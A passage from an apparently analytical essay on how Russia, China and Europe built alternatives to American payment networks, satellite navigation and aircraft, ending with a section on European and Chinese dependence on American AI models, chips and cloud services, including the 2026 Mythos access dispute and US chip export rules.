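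Messages are the easiest part of a foreign payment to replace. Eichengreen writes in *Sanctions, SWIFT, and China's Cross-Border Interbank Payments System* that banks cut off from SWIFT can still use telephones, fax machines and the internet, though these are slower, less secure and more expensive. Some Russian banks reportedly paid tens of thousands of yuan a month for secure phone lines to Chinese banks. A Russian bank can always get payment instructions to a foreign bank, but finding one willing to carry them out is much harder.

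### UnionPay and the closed Chinese market

China set up UnionPay in 2002, before most Chinese people had a Visa or a Mastercard. The government required yuan cards to carry UnionPay's brand and terminals to accept them, and foreign companies couldn't process yuan payments between Chinese banks. So UnionPay, unlike Mir, never had to win customers from an established competitor at home.

The United States wanted China to let in American card companies, and complained to the World Trade Organization in 2010. A panel ruled in 2012 that several of China's rules were discriminatory, but rejected the claim that UnionPay had a complete monopoly. American Express began processing yuan payments through a joint venture in 2020, and Mastercard did the same in 2024. By then the Chinese market was moving away from cards, and most people in cities were paying with their phones through Alipay or WeChat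 Pay.

If American companies stopped serving China, people could keep shopping within the country with almost no disruption. UnionPay is more vulnerable abroad, because foreign shops' banks decide whether to accept its cards. American sanctions could make those banks stop accepting them, as Turkish banks did with Mir.

Foreigners can also pay Chinese shops without getting a new card, because a central gateway lets them scan a QR code with the payment app they use at home. According to 经济日报's *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026), nearly 50 foreign apps had joined by September 2026 with help from Tencent, the owner of WeChat Pay, and their users could pay tens of millions of shops. Linking networks that already have users avoids the problem of attracting the first users to a new card, but each foreign operator can still leave.

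### How CIPS moves yuan

China's central bank opened the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) in October 2015, with 19 direct and 176 indirect participants. The American think tank CNAS (2022) describes the system's purpose as making yuan payments more efficient. According to *China's Building Blocks for an Alternative Monetary System* (García Herrero, 2026), Chinese policymakers had also closely studied the 2014 sanctions on Russia.

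People often call CIPS "China's SWIFT", but its main job is to move money. Suppose a Kenyan importer owes a Chinese factory a million yuan, and its bank is an indirect participant. The payment takes these steps:

1. The Kenyan bank sends an instruction, usually over SWIFT, to a bank that participates directly in CIPS and holds yuan for it.
2. The direct participant takes the million yuan from the Kenyan bank's account and tells CIPS to pay the factory's bank.
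3. CIPS moves the money from the direct participant's account to that of the factory's bank.
4. The factory's bank credits the factory.

Only direct participants have accounts in CIPS. Under rules that China's central bank revised in December 2025, these accounts can't be overdrawn and must be empty at the end of each day (GMT8 Press, 2025). The money belongs to the participating banks, not to the company that runs CIPS.

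CIPS also has its own messaging system, which direct participants can use instead of SWIFT. In 2022, few foreign banks had installed the software to read its messages, and an estimated 80 per cent of CIPS payments still used SWIFT. A bank that uses CIPS with SWIFT messages avoids dollar clearing in New York, but it still depends on SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that has twice disconnected Iranian banks.

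Steil argues in *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions* that this dependence is shrinking. Since 2024, the yuan's share of payments on SWIFT has fallen, while payments through CIPS have risen and the number of direct CIPS participants has grown from 139 to 193. Only direct participants can send CIPS messages, so Steil concludes that many payments have moved off SWIFT and no longer appear in its statistics.

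The argument is plausible but indirect, because nobody has published a newer figure to replace the 80 per cent. A rough estimate is possible from two other numbers. SWIFT gave the yuan 3.26 per cent of payments in August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *PBOC Governor Says Yuan Ranks Third Under Broader Payment Measure* (2026). Pan Gongsheng, governor of China's central bank, put the share at 6 to 7 per cent once CIPS and banks' internal networks are included, as reported by Ding (2026), in *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says*. Call all the payments on SWIFT 100, and the missing yuan payments x. Taking the middle of Pan's range,

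(3.26 + x) / (100 + x) = 0.065

which gives x ≈ 3.5. Roughly half of the yuan payments in Pan's measure would then be outside SWIFT. If Pan also added missing payments in other currencies, the proportion would be higher still. Some of the missing payments are transfers within one bank, though, and Pan has an interest in making the yuan look important.

### A busy network with a small share

CIPS handled 182.8 trillion yuan ($27.4 trillion) in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a Bloomberg count reported in 凤凰网's *CIPS前10个月交易182.8万亿元创新高，人民币国际化转向投资驱动* (2026). At the end of August it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, and nearly 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions were using it.

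CIPS, China's payment network, averaged about $134 billion a day over about 205 working days. CHIPS, the main private clearing system for dollars, was already handling $1.8 trillion a day in 2022, about 13 times as much. Eichengreen put the ratio at 40 to 1 in 2022, so CIPS has been catching up.

Most of the money that passes through CIPS, China's cross-border payment system, has little to do with trade in goods. China's goods trade was worth about 44 trillion yuan in 2024, and companies settle only about 30 per cent of it in yuan. Goldman Sachs, cited by 凤凰网, found that bond investment made up 46 per cent of cross-border yuan transactions. A large total for CIPS is therefore weak evidence that foreign companies could keep trading if they lost access to dollars.

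The yuan has made more progress in trade finance, the loans and guarantees that banks provide while goods are in transit. According to Swift, its share was 7.00 per cent in mid-2026, compared with 5.51 per cent for the euro and 82.50 per cent for the dollar. The yuan is less useful to foreigners as savings because China restricts how money enters and leaves the country. García Herrero calls the result a "closed loop", in which Chinese institutions both issue and buy most of the yuan debt sold abroad.

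### What happened when Russia needed CIPS

Russia and China now settle almost all their trade in their own currencies, according to The Star's *As de-dollarisation trends persist, can the yuan take the euro's place?* (2026). Without yuan payments, Russia would have had a much harder time after 2022.

But CIPS could not make Chinese banks take Russian business. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Large Chinese banks began delaying or rejecting Russian payments, including many for ordinary goods. In March 2024 China's exports to Russia fell by about 16 per cent from a year earlier, the first such fall since 2022. Traders turned to smaller banks with no American business and to middlemen who charged fees. Exports for the whole year still rose slightly, so the sanctions seem to have made this trade slower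 and more expensive without stopping it.

The Atlantic Council's *Not so fast* gives the example of Bangladesh, which agreed in 2023 to pay a Russian company in yuan for work on a nuclear power plant, using a Chinese bank and CIPS. But in 2024 Bangladesh was still putting money for the project into a domestic account because banks worried about sanctions.

Steil thinks the move from SWIFT to CIPS will weaken American sanctions, while a reply in Fair Observer argues that the foundations of the dollar's power are intact. These claims are partly about different things. CIPS messages make it harder for the United States to see a payment, which helps a bank that wants to hide it, but they don't reduce a bank's need for dollars. The United States will therefore probably lose information about payments first and remain able to deter large banks for much longer.

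### INSTEX and its one transaction

In 2019, Europe tried to get round American sanctions on Iran. The United States had reimposed them after leaving the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. France, Germany and Britain wanted to preserve the deal, which meant giving Iran some of the trade it had been promised. The European Union had already forbidden its companies to obey the sanctions, but most large ones left Iran anyway.

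The three governments founded INSTEX, a company in Paris, in January 2019. It was meant to let European and Iranian firms trade without banks having to send money between Europe and Iran. Say a German company sells €1 million of medicine to an Iranian hospital, while an Italian company buys €1 million of Iranian pistachios. INSTEX would have the Italian importer pay the German exporter, and a partner company in Tehran would have the hospital pay the pistachio farmer.

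INSTEX could work only if trade was roughly balanced. Most of what Europe had bought from Iran was oil, and European refiners stopped buying it for fear of American sanctions. The European Union's imports from Iran fell from about €10 billion in 2017 to about €0.7 billion in 2019. That left little money from European importers to pay exporters, even if the exporters had been willing to use INSTEX. In May 2019 a senior US Treasury official warned INSTEX's president that anyone involved could lose access to the American financial system.

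INSTEX completed its only known transaction in March 2020, when a German company sold Iran about €500,000 of medical supplies. Six more European countries had agreed to become shareholders by then. INSTEX's owners closed it in early 2023 and blamed Iran for blocking further deals. Iran was unenthusiastic because it wanted to sell oil, not just buy medicine. INSTEX failed almost completely to achieve its founders' aim of preserving trade with Iran.

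### Europe sells one card scheme and fails to build another

European banks owned Visa Europe, a large card scheme, until 2016, when they sold it to the American company Visa for more than €18 billion. Europay, another European scheme, had merged with Mastercard in 2002. Some countries also gave up national schemes. The Netherlands replaced its PIN cards with Mastercard and Visa products in 2012, partly so that Dutch people could use the same card abroad.

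International card schemes, mainly Visa and Mastercard, handled 61 per cent of payments made with euro-area cards in 2022, according to the European Central Bank. In 2023, 13 of the 20 euro-area countries had no national card scheme. France, Germany, Italy and Belgium still have one, but their cards usually also carry a Visa or Mastercard brand for use in other countries.

Several attempts at a European card scheme failed. An alliance formed in 2007 tried to link national schemes, but gradually stopped operating. French and German banks led a project called Monnet, but abandoned it in 2012 because they couldn't agree on who would pay for it and European regulators were challenging the fees that would have funded it. In 2020, sixteen banks founded the European Payments Initiative (EPI) to try again, at an expected cost of more than a billion euros. Spanish banks and several large German ones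 pulled out, and in early 2022 EPI dropped its plans for a card.

The banks had good reasons for caution. Each would have had to pay for cards that did the same job as its customers' existing cards, without knowing whether other banks would join. Protection from American pressure would have benefited Europe as a whole, and a bank can't charge its customers for that.

### Wero starts with payments between friends

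EPI then built Wero, a mobile payment service that moves money directly between bank accounts within seconds. It opened in Germany, France and Belgium in 2024. Wero uses the euro area's existing system for instant transfers, which European law now requires banks to offer, so it needs neither a card scheme nor a new settlement system.

Wero's first users paid friends and relatives. This was a sensible place to start, because these payments only require both people to have accounts at member banks, whereas a card is useful only if shops accept it. By late 2025 EPI counted more than 40 million users, though many had come from older national services that Wero absorbed. Wero has since begun to serve online shops and is taking over iDEAL, the service that Dutch people use for most online purchases.

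Spain, Italy, Portugal and the Nordic countries have their own popular phone payment services. In February 2026 the operators agreed with EPI to connect these services, which would cover about 130 million people. As with China's QR gateway, users could keep their current apps. Payments in physical shops are the largest part of the market and the hardest to win, because tapping a card is already quick and easy.

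Wero would probably keep working if Visa and Mastercard left Europe. But it relies on phones that run Apple's or Google's software, and both companies quickly switched off payment services in Russia in 2022.

### The judges who lost their cards

Few Europeans expected an American cut-off until it happened to officials at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on the court, which had investigated American forces in Afghanistan and issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. By the end of the year the United States had sanctioned eleven of its judges and prosecutors, including judges from France and Slovenia.

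Nicolas Guillou, the French judge, told *Le Monde* that he had lost his accounts with American companies such as Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal. Expedia cancelled his booking for a hotel in France. He could no longer use Visa, Mastercard or American Express, and he said some European banks had also closed the accounts of people under sanctions. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost her credit cards too. News reports said Microsoft had cut off the chief prosecutor's email, though the company denied suspending services to the Court. The Court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product.

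These are firsthand accounts from a few people, but they agree with each other and with how sanctions work. They also show that an American company can refuse an entirely domestic payment, such as when a judge buys groceries in The Hague with money in a Dutch bank. Russia had removed this weakness with its 2014 law.

A European card would have solved only part of the problem. The banks that closed accounts weren't American, and some presumably closed them to protect their dollar business. Europe would also need to protect those banks, or require them to serve customers whom the United States has punished.

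### The digital euro in late 2026

The European Central Bank (ECB) wants to issue a digital euro, central bank money that people could spend by phone or card. Reuters' *Digital euro clears key hurdle* (2026) describes it as a way to make the euro area less reliant on American cards as relations with the United States worsen. The ECB expects to spend about €1.3 billion before launching it and €320 million a year after that, so launching it and running it for 20 years would cost less than half of what Galileo has cost so far.

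In early December 2026 the digital euro had no legal basis. The European Commission proposed a law in 2023. A parliamentary committee backed it on 23 June 2026, and the full Parliament voted on 9 July to open negotiations with national governments, over the objections of two right-wing groups (Bonini, *Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice 'sì'*, 2026). The Commission was aiming for an agreement by the end of the year (EconoTimes, *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules*, 2026). An ECB official said the early departure of the bank's president, Christine Lagarde, would not delay the project (Euronews, *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says*, 2026).

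The ECB's *Digital euro progress report* (2026), published on 2 December, sets a trial for the second half of 2027. The trial will involve 36 payment companies, some shops, and staff at the ECB and 19 national central banks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026). The trial version won't be legal tender. If the digital euro law passes in time, the ECB could issue the currency in 2029.

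Legal tender status would solve the problem of getting the first shops and customers to join. Under the Commission's proposal, most shops that take electronic payments would have to accept the digital euro, and banks would have to offer it to customers who ask. Russia imposed similar requirements for Mir in 2017, but the European plan would not require anyone to receive wages in digital euros. Banks have lobbied hard against parts of the plan because they would pay much of the cost of connecting customers and could lose deposits and card fees.

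A digital euro might also have helped Guillou, depending on the final law. People would hold it through a bank or payment company, which might still fear American sanctions. But the Commission's proposal would let people without a bank account hold digital euros through a public body such as a post office, which has much less reason to care about access to dollars.

### Which payments would survive

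These are the likely results if American companies and banks refused to serve a whole country or region:

| Network | Payments at home | Payments across borders | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir and NSPK | Continue | Only in a few friendly places | Tested since 2022 |
| SPFS | Continue | Some, but foreign users risk sanctions | Tested since 2022 |
| UnionPay | Continue | Uncertain, since foreign banks may stop | Untested for China as a whole |
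| CIPS | Not its purpose | Continue with banks that can do without dollars | Partly tested by Russia's trade |
| INSTEX | Not its purpose | One sale of about €500,000 | Tested, and closed in 2023 |
| Euro-area cards | Continue only where there is a national scheme | Mostly fail | The Court sanctions, for individuals |
| Wero | Continue between member banks | Continue between member countries | Untested |
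| Digital euro | Not yet issued | Not yet issued | None |

If Visa and Mastercard withdrew from Europe completely, people would still receive wages and pay rent, because ordinary bank transfers in euros don't use either network. But shops in about thirteen countries would have to go back to cash or improvise with phone transfers. A complete withdrawal is unlikely, because Visa and Mastercard earn a great deal in Europe and would lobby against it, whereas sanctions on particular people or banks cost them almost nothing.

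Governments have protected domestic payments because they can give orders to every bank and shop involved, but they have no such power over a bank in Istanbul or Dubai. Turkish banks chose the dollar even though Russia had gas and tourists to offer Turkey. China comes closest to overcoming this limit, because so many foreign companies want to trade with it that their banks have a reason to keep some yuan business whatever Washington prefers.

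## Whether these projects were balancing against American power

A government appears to be balancing against the United States when it pays billions for a service it could have free and says it wants independence. Beidleman did not test whether American power had caused the Galileo project, although he subtitled his study of it "Balancing for Position in Space".

Layne's idea of leash-slipping seems to fit better because it does not require Europeans to fear an American attack. But his cases were all military, so the idea applies much more easily to Galileo's encrypted signal than to a bank card or an airliner.

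The best evidence for balancing is the money spent on these projects. Brooks and Wohlforth, the main critics of the idea of soft balancing, gave little weight to speeches in favour of a "multipolar" world, since making a speech requires no sacrifice. Europe's spending of €19 billion on satellite navigation is harder to dismiss.

### Brooks and Wohlforth's test

Brooks and Wohlforth count a state's action as balancing only if the state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. The state must also expect the action to make it safer from an American threat. Before concluding that a state was balancing, they look for four other motives: making money, dealing with a danger in its own region, opposing a particular American policy, and pleasing voters or interest groups at home.

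Leaders with any of these motives may find it useful to talk about checking American power. So the two scholars look instead at whether a policy could constrain the United States, and at what the government was willing to give up for it.

Russian arms sales show how the test works. In 2001 only a tenth of Russian defence firms had orders from their own government, and the rest badly needed foreign customers. Brooks and Wohlforth argued that Russia would have been just as keen to sell weapons to China and India if the United States had cut its defence spending by two-thirds. They found no balancing in Russia's partnerships with those countries, its nuclear work in Iran, European defence cooperation or opposition to the Iraq war. They did not examine aircraft, navigation or payments, so applying their test to those projects goes beyond their evidence.

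The test is also strict. It requires a direct threat to a state's security, which excludes leash-slipping almost by definition. T. V. Paul, who helped start the debate, thought states were still balancing in new ways, according to a 2020 review of his book *Restraining Great Powers*. Art, Brooks and colleagues (2005), in *Correspondence*, debated whether to widen the definition of balancing. For civilian technology, it makes sense to keep the question about American power but drop the requirement of a direct threat, because states don't build card payment schemes to protect themselves from invasion.

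### Airbus and GLONASS

Airbus and GLONASS began while there were two superpowers, so America's later position as the only superpower cannot have caused either. Economic interest explains Airbus well.

Even in 1967, when ministers agreed on Airbus, French leaders may have had a motive to balance against American power that their German partners didn't share. Charles de Gaulle was president, and according to Layne he had concluded after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that the United States already dominated the world. Beidleman lists Airbus with France's nuclear weapons and its departure from NATO's military command as parts of a French drive for autonomy. But French leaders accepted American engines on the A300, and a government that cared most about autonomy would probably have insisted on European ones.

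GLONASS began as ordinary military competition between superpowers. Russia's decision to rebuild it in 2001, ten years after the Soviet collapse and a year after the United States stopped degrading GPS, is harder to classify. Brooks and Wohlforth saw Russia's increased military spending as an attempt to stop the decay of its armed forces. By 2000 only 20 per cent of Russia's weapons were modern, compared with 60 to 80 per cent in NATO countries. Repairing a failing satellite system may have had the same purpose.

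Still, decay explains why GLONASS needed repair better than it explains why Russia chose to repair it. Russian civilians could have used GPS for free, but the armed forces needed a signal that the United States couldn't switch off. That need would have been less pressing if the United States had been weaker, so the rebuilding was probably in part balancing against American power.

### Galileo's changing motives

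In his doctoral dissertation, *Galileo: Power, Pride, and Profit*, Gleason (2009) weighed European motives at four moments when governments had to decide whether or how to continue the project. He looked mainly at who ran it, who paid for it and what officials said about it. He gave little weight to words such as "autonomy" and "strategic", preferring more concrete evidence.

Gleason concluded that economic and civilian motives mattered most for Galileo in 1999, when civilian bodies led the work and the armed forces showed little interest. By early 2002 transport ministers doubted that private investors would pay, but heads of government and senior military officers pressed them to go ahead, and Gleason judged that power and security had become the main motives. In 2004 Europe agreed to move its encrypted signal away from the American one, which he thought it would not have done if its main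 concern had been American power. In 2007 the private financing collapsed and the European Union paid for everything, which led him to conclude that security was again the main motive.

Gleason admits that these weightings are subjective. His security motives also include fears that had little to do with the United States. China tested an anti-satellite weapon in January 2007, and European leaders worried about Russian threats to their energy supplies. A government that wants its own satellites because of China and Russia is not balancing against the United States. The failure of the commercial plan also does not prove that security had become the motive, because Galileo had already received almost €2 billion of public money and several countries had jobs and contracts to protect.

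The dispute over frequencies is better evidence of Europe's attitude to American power. Beidleman thought that overlaying Galileo's encrypted signal on the American M-code would have forced Washington to include Europe in decisions about jamming. The European Union said the two sides needed a political agreement on this before any crisis. Brooks and Wohlforth would probably call Europe's approach bargaining, in which a state seeks a say in American decisions without trying to reduce American power. Europe gave up the leverage of overlapping signals in 2004.

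Europe had also tried to avoid building its own system. According to Beidleman, it first hoped for an international civilian system under the United Nations, but the United States would not give up control of GPS and did not want to run a second system. Europeans were objecting to foreign control, and they could have made the same objection if a much weaker power had owned GPS. Britain planned its own satellites in 2018 after the European Union shut it out of Galileo's secret work, even though the Union was not a dominant military power.

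Defenders of the balancing explanation can reply that only a country with America's wealth and worldwide military forces would have built GPS and let everyone use it, so Europe's dependence on it came from American power. This is probably true, but by that standard almost any attempt to compete with a large American supplier would count as balancing.

Scholars disagree about the European defence policy that Galileo was supposed to support. Posen (2006), in *European Union Security and Defense Policy*, thought balance-of-power theory explained it best, even though Europe was very secure and most of its countries belonged to NATO. Brooks and Wohlforth thought Europeans were preparing for a time when American forces would be less willing to help them. After the Kosovo war of 1999, in which Europe relied heavily on American air power, several governments decided that their defence policy needed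 its own satellite navigation. If they feared that the Americans would not help next time, a less active United States would have made Galileo more attractive, whereas balancing predicts that it would have made Galileo less attractive.

*Galileo, the Long Road to European Autonomy* (2010), published by the French research institute Ifri, dates the project's launch to 1999 and lists "strategic independence" among its intended benefits. That fairly describes what many supporters wanted, and it is close to leash-slipping. But the commercial hopes were also real, and without them Britain and Germany might never have agreed to start.

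### BeiDou and Taiwan

BeiDou is the strongest candidate for balancing. Chinese forces might fight American ones over Taiwan, and they could not safely rely on a signal their opponent controlled. China would have needed an alternative much less if the United States had been too weak to intervene. BeiDou's use in guiding weapons is hard balancing. *To Be More Precise*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, describes the system as a way for China to extend its military reach, gain influence abroad and help bring about a multipolar world.

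Brooks and Wohlforth argue, in discussing Chinese arms purchases, that the end of the Cold War cannot have caused China's ambition to strengthen its position over Taiwan, because China has had that ambition since 1949. The same reasoning applies to BeiDou, which was first proposed in 1983. This is a good argument against unipolarity as the cause, but a weaker one against American power, which was the main obstacle to China's ambition both before and after 1991. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that China was buying weapons partly because of American military support for Taiwan.

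Military needs only partly explain BeiDou. By 2012 China had a regional system that already covered Taiwan, but it went on to extend the system worldwide. Its armed forces may have wanted to operate farther away, but the global system also helped Chinese companies. Sewall and colleagues describe BeiDou as a foundation for selling Chinese infrastructure abroad.

Economic interest explains the C919 even better, since the aircraft competes with a European airliner as well as an American one. The C919 could still be part of economic prebalancing. But prebalancing looks just like ordinary industrial policy until a government uses the new industry to build weapons, and even then it is hard to show that the government planned this from the start.

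### Sanctions and payment networks

Russians used Visa and Mastercard for more than twenty years while the United States was the only great power. The Russian parliament passed its law on card processing within about two months after the companies cut off Bank Rossiya. The timing suggests that Russia was reacting to particular sanctions over Crimea. Brooks and Wohlforth would class this as a policy dispute.

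The best objection is that these sanctions were frightening only because so many payments depend on American companies and banks. On this view, Russia was responding to American power, and Crimea was only the occasion for using it. Mir also partly resembles leash-slipping, since Russia wanted to continue a foreign policy that the United States opposed. But Mir's backers were mainly trying to keep Russian shops open, and there is little sign that they expected a domestic card to weaken the United States.

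INSTEX, the European company for trade with Iran, comes closer to soft balancing. Three American allies openly set up an institution to get around American sanctions. But they were trying to save one agreement, the Iran nuclear deal, and would have had no reason to found the company if the United States had stayed in it. They also had little success persuading European businesses to make sacrifices for it.

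The digital euro is a response to general dependence on American payment cards rather than to one dispute, so it is closer to leash-slipping than INSTEX was. However, the European Central Bank also wants people to keep using public money as cash declines.

### What the projects cost and what happened in a cut-off

These are the results for the projects whose public cost is at least partly known. The years run from the decision to build the system to its first service:

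| Project | Years to service | Public cost | Remaining dependence | Result when cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A300 | 7 (1967–1974) | About $1.5 billion in 1974 dollars, by Baldwin and Krugman's estimate | American engines | Not cut off |
| GLONASS | 17 (1976–1993) | Over $10 billion budgeted for 2012–2020, later reduced | Foreign electronics, in unknown amounts | Newer satellites years late, but service continued |
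| BeiDou | From 1994, 6 in China and 26 worldwide | $9–10.6 billion by 2020, much of it planned spending | Swiss backup clocks on some earlier satellites | Not cut off |
| Galileo | 17 (1999–2016) | About €19 billion by the end of 2026, including EGNOS | Foreign rockets for some launches | Lost Russian rockets in 2022 and used American ones |
| Mir | Under 2 (2014–2015) | About $100 million in starting capital | Imported card chips and foreign phones | Worked at home, but few foreign banks accept it |
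| C919 | 15 (2008–2023) | About $9 billion, or $49–72 billion in support for the whole company | Western engines and many other systems | Some American sales stopped for five weeks |
| MC-21 | Not yet in service | Part of a 770 billion rouble plan for Russian aircraft | None, according to Rostec | At least five years late |

The cost figures cover different things, so they only roughly show how much each government was willing to spend. Mir was quick and cheap partly because Russia already had the banks, shops and card terminals it needed. Satellites and airliners took much longer to build, which gave their owners more time to become dependent on foreign parts.

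Russia's payment system is the only one of these projects that has faced the large-scale cut-off its owners feared. The United States has never withdrawn GPS from Europe or China. Galileo and BeiDou work, but nobody knows how well phone networks, airlines and armies would manage if they suddenly had to rely on those systems alone.

### Which American abilities shrank

A project can reduce American power even if nobody intended it to, and a deliberate attempt can fail. Airbus's founders said little about American power, yet Airbus has taken more business from an American company than any other project in the table. INSTEX, which openly defied Washington, is known to have completed only one sale.

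The United States has lost much of its ability to deny others satellite navigation by degrading GPS, because most phones now use other systems too. It can still jam the open signals over a battlefield, and the 2004 agreement with Europe made this easier. The new systems weren't the only reason GPS became more dependable, since the United States stopped adding deliberate errors to it before Europe had approved Galileo's development.

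Washington's power to isolate a bank has changed less. The United States can no longer stop a sanctioned Russian bank's customers from paying by card in Moscow, and it probably sees fewer of the messages banks send each other. But foreign banks still fear losing access to dollars, as the Turkish banks did when they dropped Mir.

American companies lost monopoly profits mainly in aircraft, where competition from Airbus held down Boeing's prices. Some of Boeing's loss was a gain for other Americans, including airlines and General Electric, which sold engines to Airbus. GPS was free, so it had no such profits to lose. American chip makers have gained business by selling receivers that work with all four global navigation systems.

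Washington's power to refuse export licences has hardly shrunk for COMAC or Airbus. Washington has lost that power over the MC-21, but only because it refused the licences.

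## What Europe and China are building to depend less on American AI

A European bank that wants an AI model to check its software for security flaws depends on a chain of suppliers. Its staff use an application that sends their requests to a trained model. The model is a large file of numbers that a developer has spent months adjusting, and it runs in a data centre, usually owned by a cloud company. The data centre contains thousands of specialised chips, which one company designs and another makes. People in the industry call the chips and data centres "compute".

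American companies lead at nearly every layer:

| Layer | Who leads in late 2026 | How someone could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Refuse an export licence |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan), using machines from ASML (Netherlands) | Forbid TSMC to serve a customer, or refuse to export the machines |
| Data centres | American companies, with the largest site in Tennessee | Refuse to rent out computing time |
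| Trained models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (United States) | Switch off access |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (United States) | Close the customer's account |
| Applications | OpenAI, Microsoft and other American companies | Close the account or remove a feature |

In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, second and third. Europe's strongest position is in chipmaking, because only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. But those machines contain American technology, so the US government has some control over where ASML can sell them.

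A cut-off would hurt much faster at some layers than at others. Installed chips keep working for years, much as an airliner does after its maker stops selling new ones. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes. It can't switch off an open-weight model, whose trained numbers it has published, because anyone with a downloaded copy and enough compute can keep running it.

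### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws people have missed for decades and quickly write code to exploit them. Anthropic feared that attackers would use the model, so it withheld it from the public and set up Project Glasswing, which let chosen organisations use Mythos to repair their own systems first. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe’s AI safety apparatus*, 12 American technology companies formed the inner circle, and about 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name also got access.

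Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only the German agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about its Mythos model, which the agency had not been able to test. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* reported that the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury had received briefings on the model, while no EU institution seemed to have access.

This was a security problem as well as a diplomatic slight. According to The Next Web, Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use, and no European institution could see the findings. The American bank JPMorgan Chase was one of the launch partners, so it might have known about flaws in software that a European competitor was running.

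Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several governments demanded access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The European Commission sent officials to San Francisco to ask for it, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. American officials had blocked wider distribution on security grounds, so the decision wasn't only Anthropic's. Yet the US Treasury had asked to use Mythos on its own systems. In The Next Web's view, this contrast upset Europeans more than the model itself did.

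OpenAI saw an opportunity, and in May it was discussing giving the Commission access to a model of its own that could find security flaws (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. CPO Magazine reported that Anthropic said the next day it was adding about 150 organisations in about 15 countries.

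### Nineteen days without Fable 5

ENISA soon lost its access. On 12 June the US government issued an export control directive covering two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 had been on general release for only three days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled access in response.

The directive barred foreigners from using the models, even in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The US government could not degrade GPS only for foreigners either. But an AI company has a list of its customers, so it could probably learn to exclude foreigners more precisely.

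Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, could still use the older Mythos Preview, but ENISA could not (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). By 27 June the government had cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations (Euronews, 2026, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*). According to the German Marshall Fund, approved government bodies and Glasswing participants regained access on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

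The government had acted because researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that might have let people use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic added new safeguards before releasing it again. The episode is therefore weak evidence that Washington would cut off its allies to win a trade dispute, but much better evidence that it can remove a leading model worldwide in a day and that foreigners can't count on being first to get it back.

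European politicians called Anthropic's halt on access to its top AI models a "wake-up call" (Euronews, *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models*, 2026). Austria wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, suggesting that the EU consider hosting Anthropic (The News International, *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty*, 2026). It isn't clear that this would have helped. An American company has to obey American law wherever its servers are, and even if Anthropic moved to Europe altogether, it would still need chips from Nvidia or another American company.

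### Limits on buying and renting chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But in January 2026 it began reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal (Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*). Exporters had to show, among other things, that there were enough chips for American customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

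Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, said in guidance issued in May that chips for a Chinese-owned company need a licence wherever the company is located. But a Malaysian firm could buy the chips for its own data centre and sell computing time to a customer in Beijing. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, Chinese companies were renting computing power abroad in 2026 equivalent to about a million H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. The article gives a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

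A new American rule may prevent that growth. Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide "significant" compute to Chinese companies. BIS says the rule aims to stop people using remote access to get round the limits on shipping chips.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so

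1,980 × 8 ≈ 15,800

and 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips. A Chinese company can still rent enough compute to run a modest service, but training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among several sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together.

Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have introduced worldwide licensing for chips and export controls on some trained models. The government had stopped enforcing that rule four months after issuing it.

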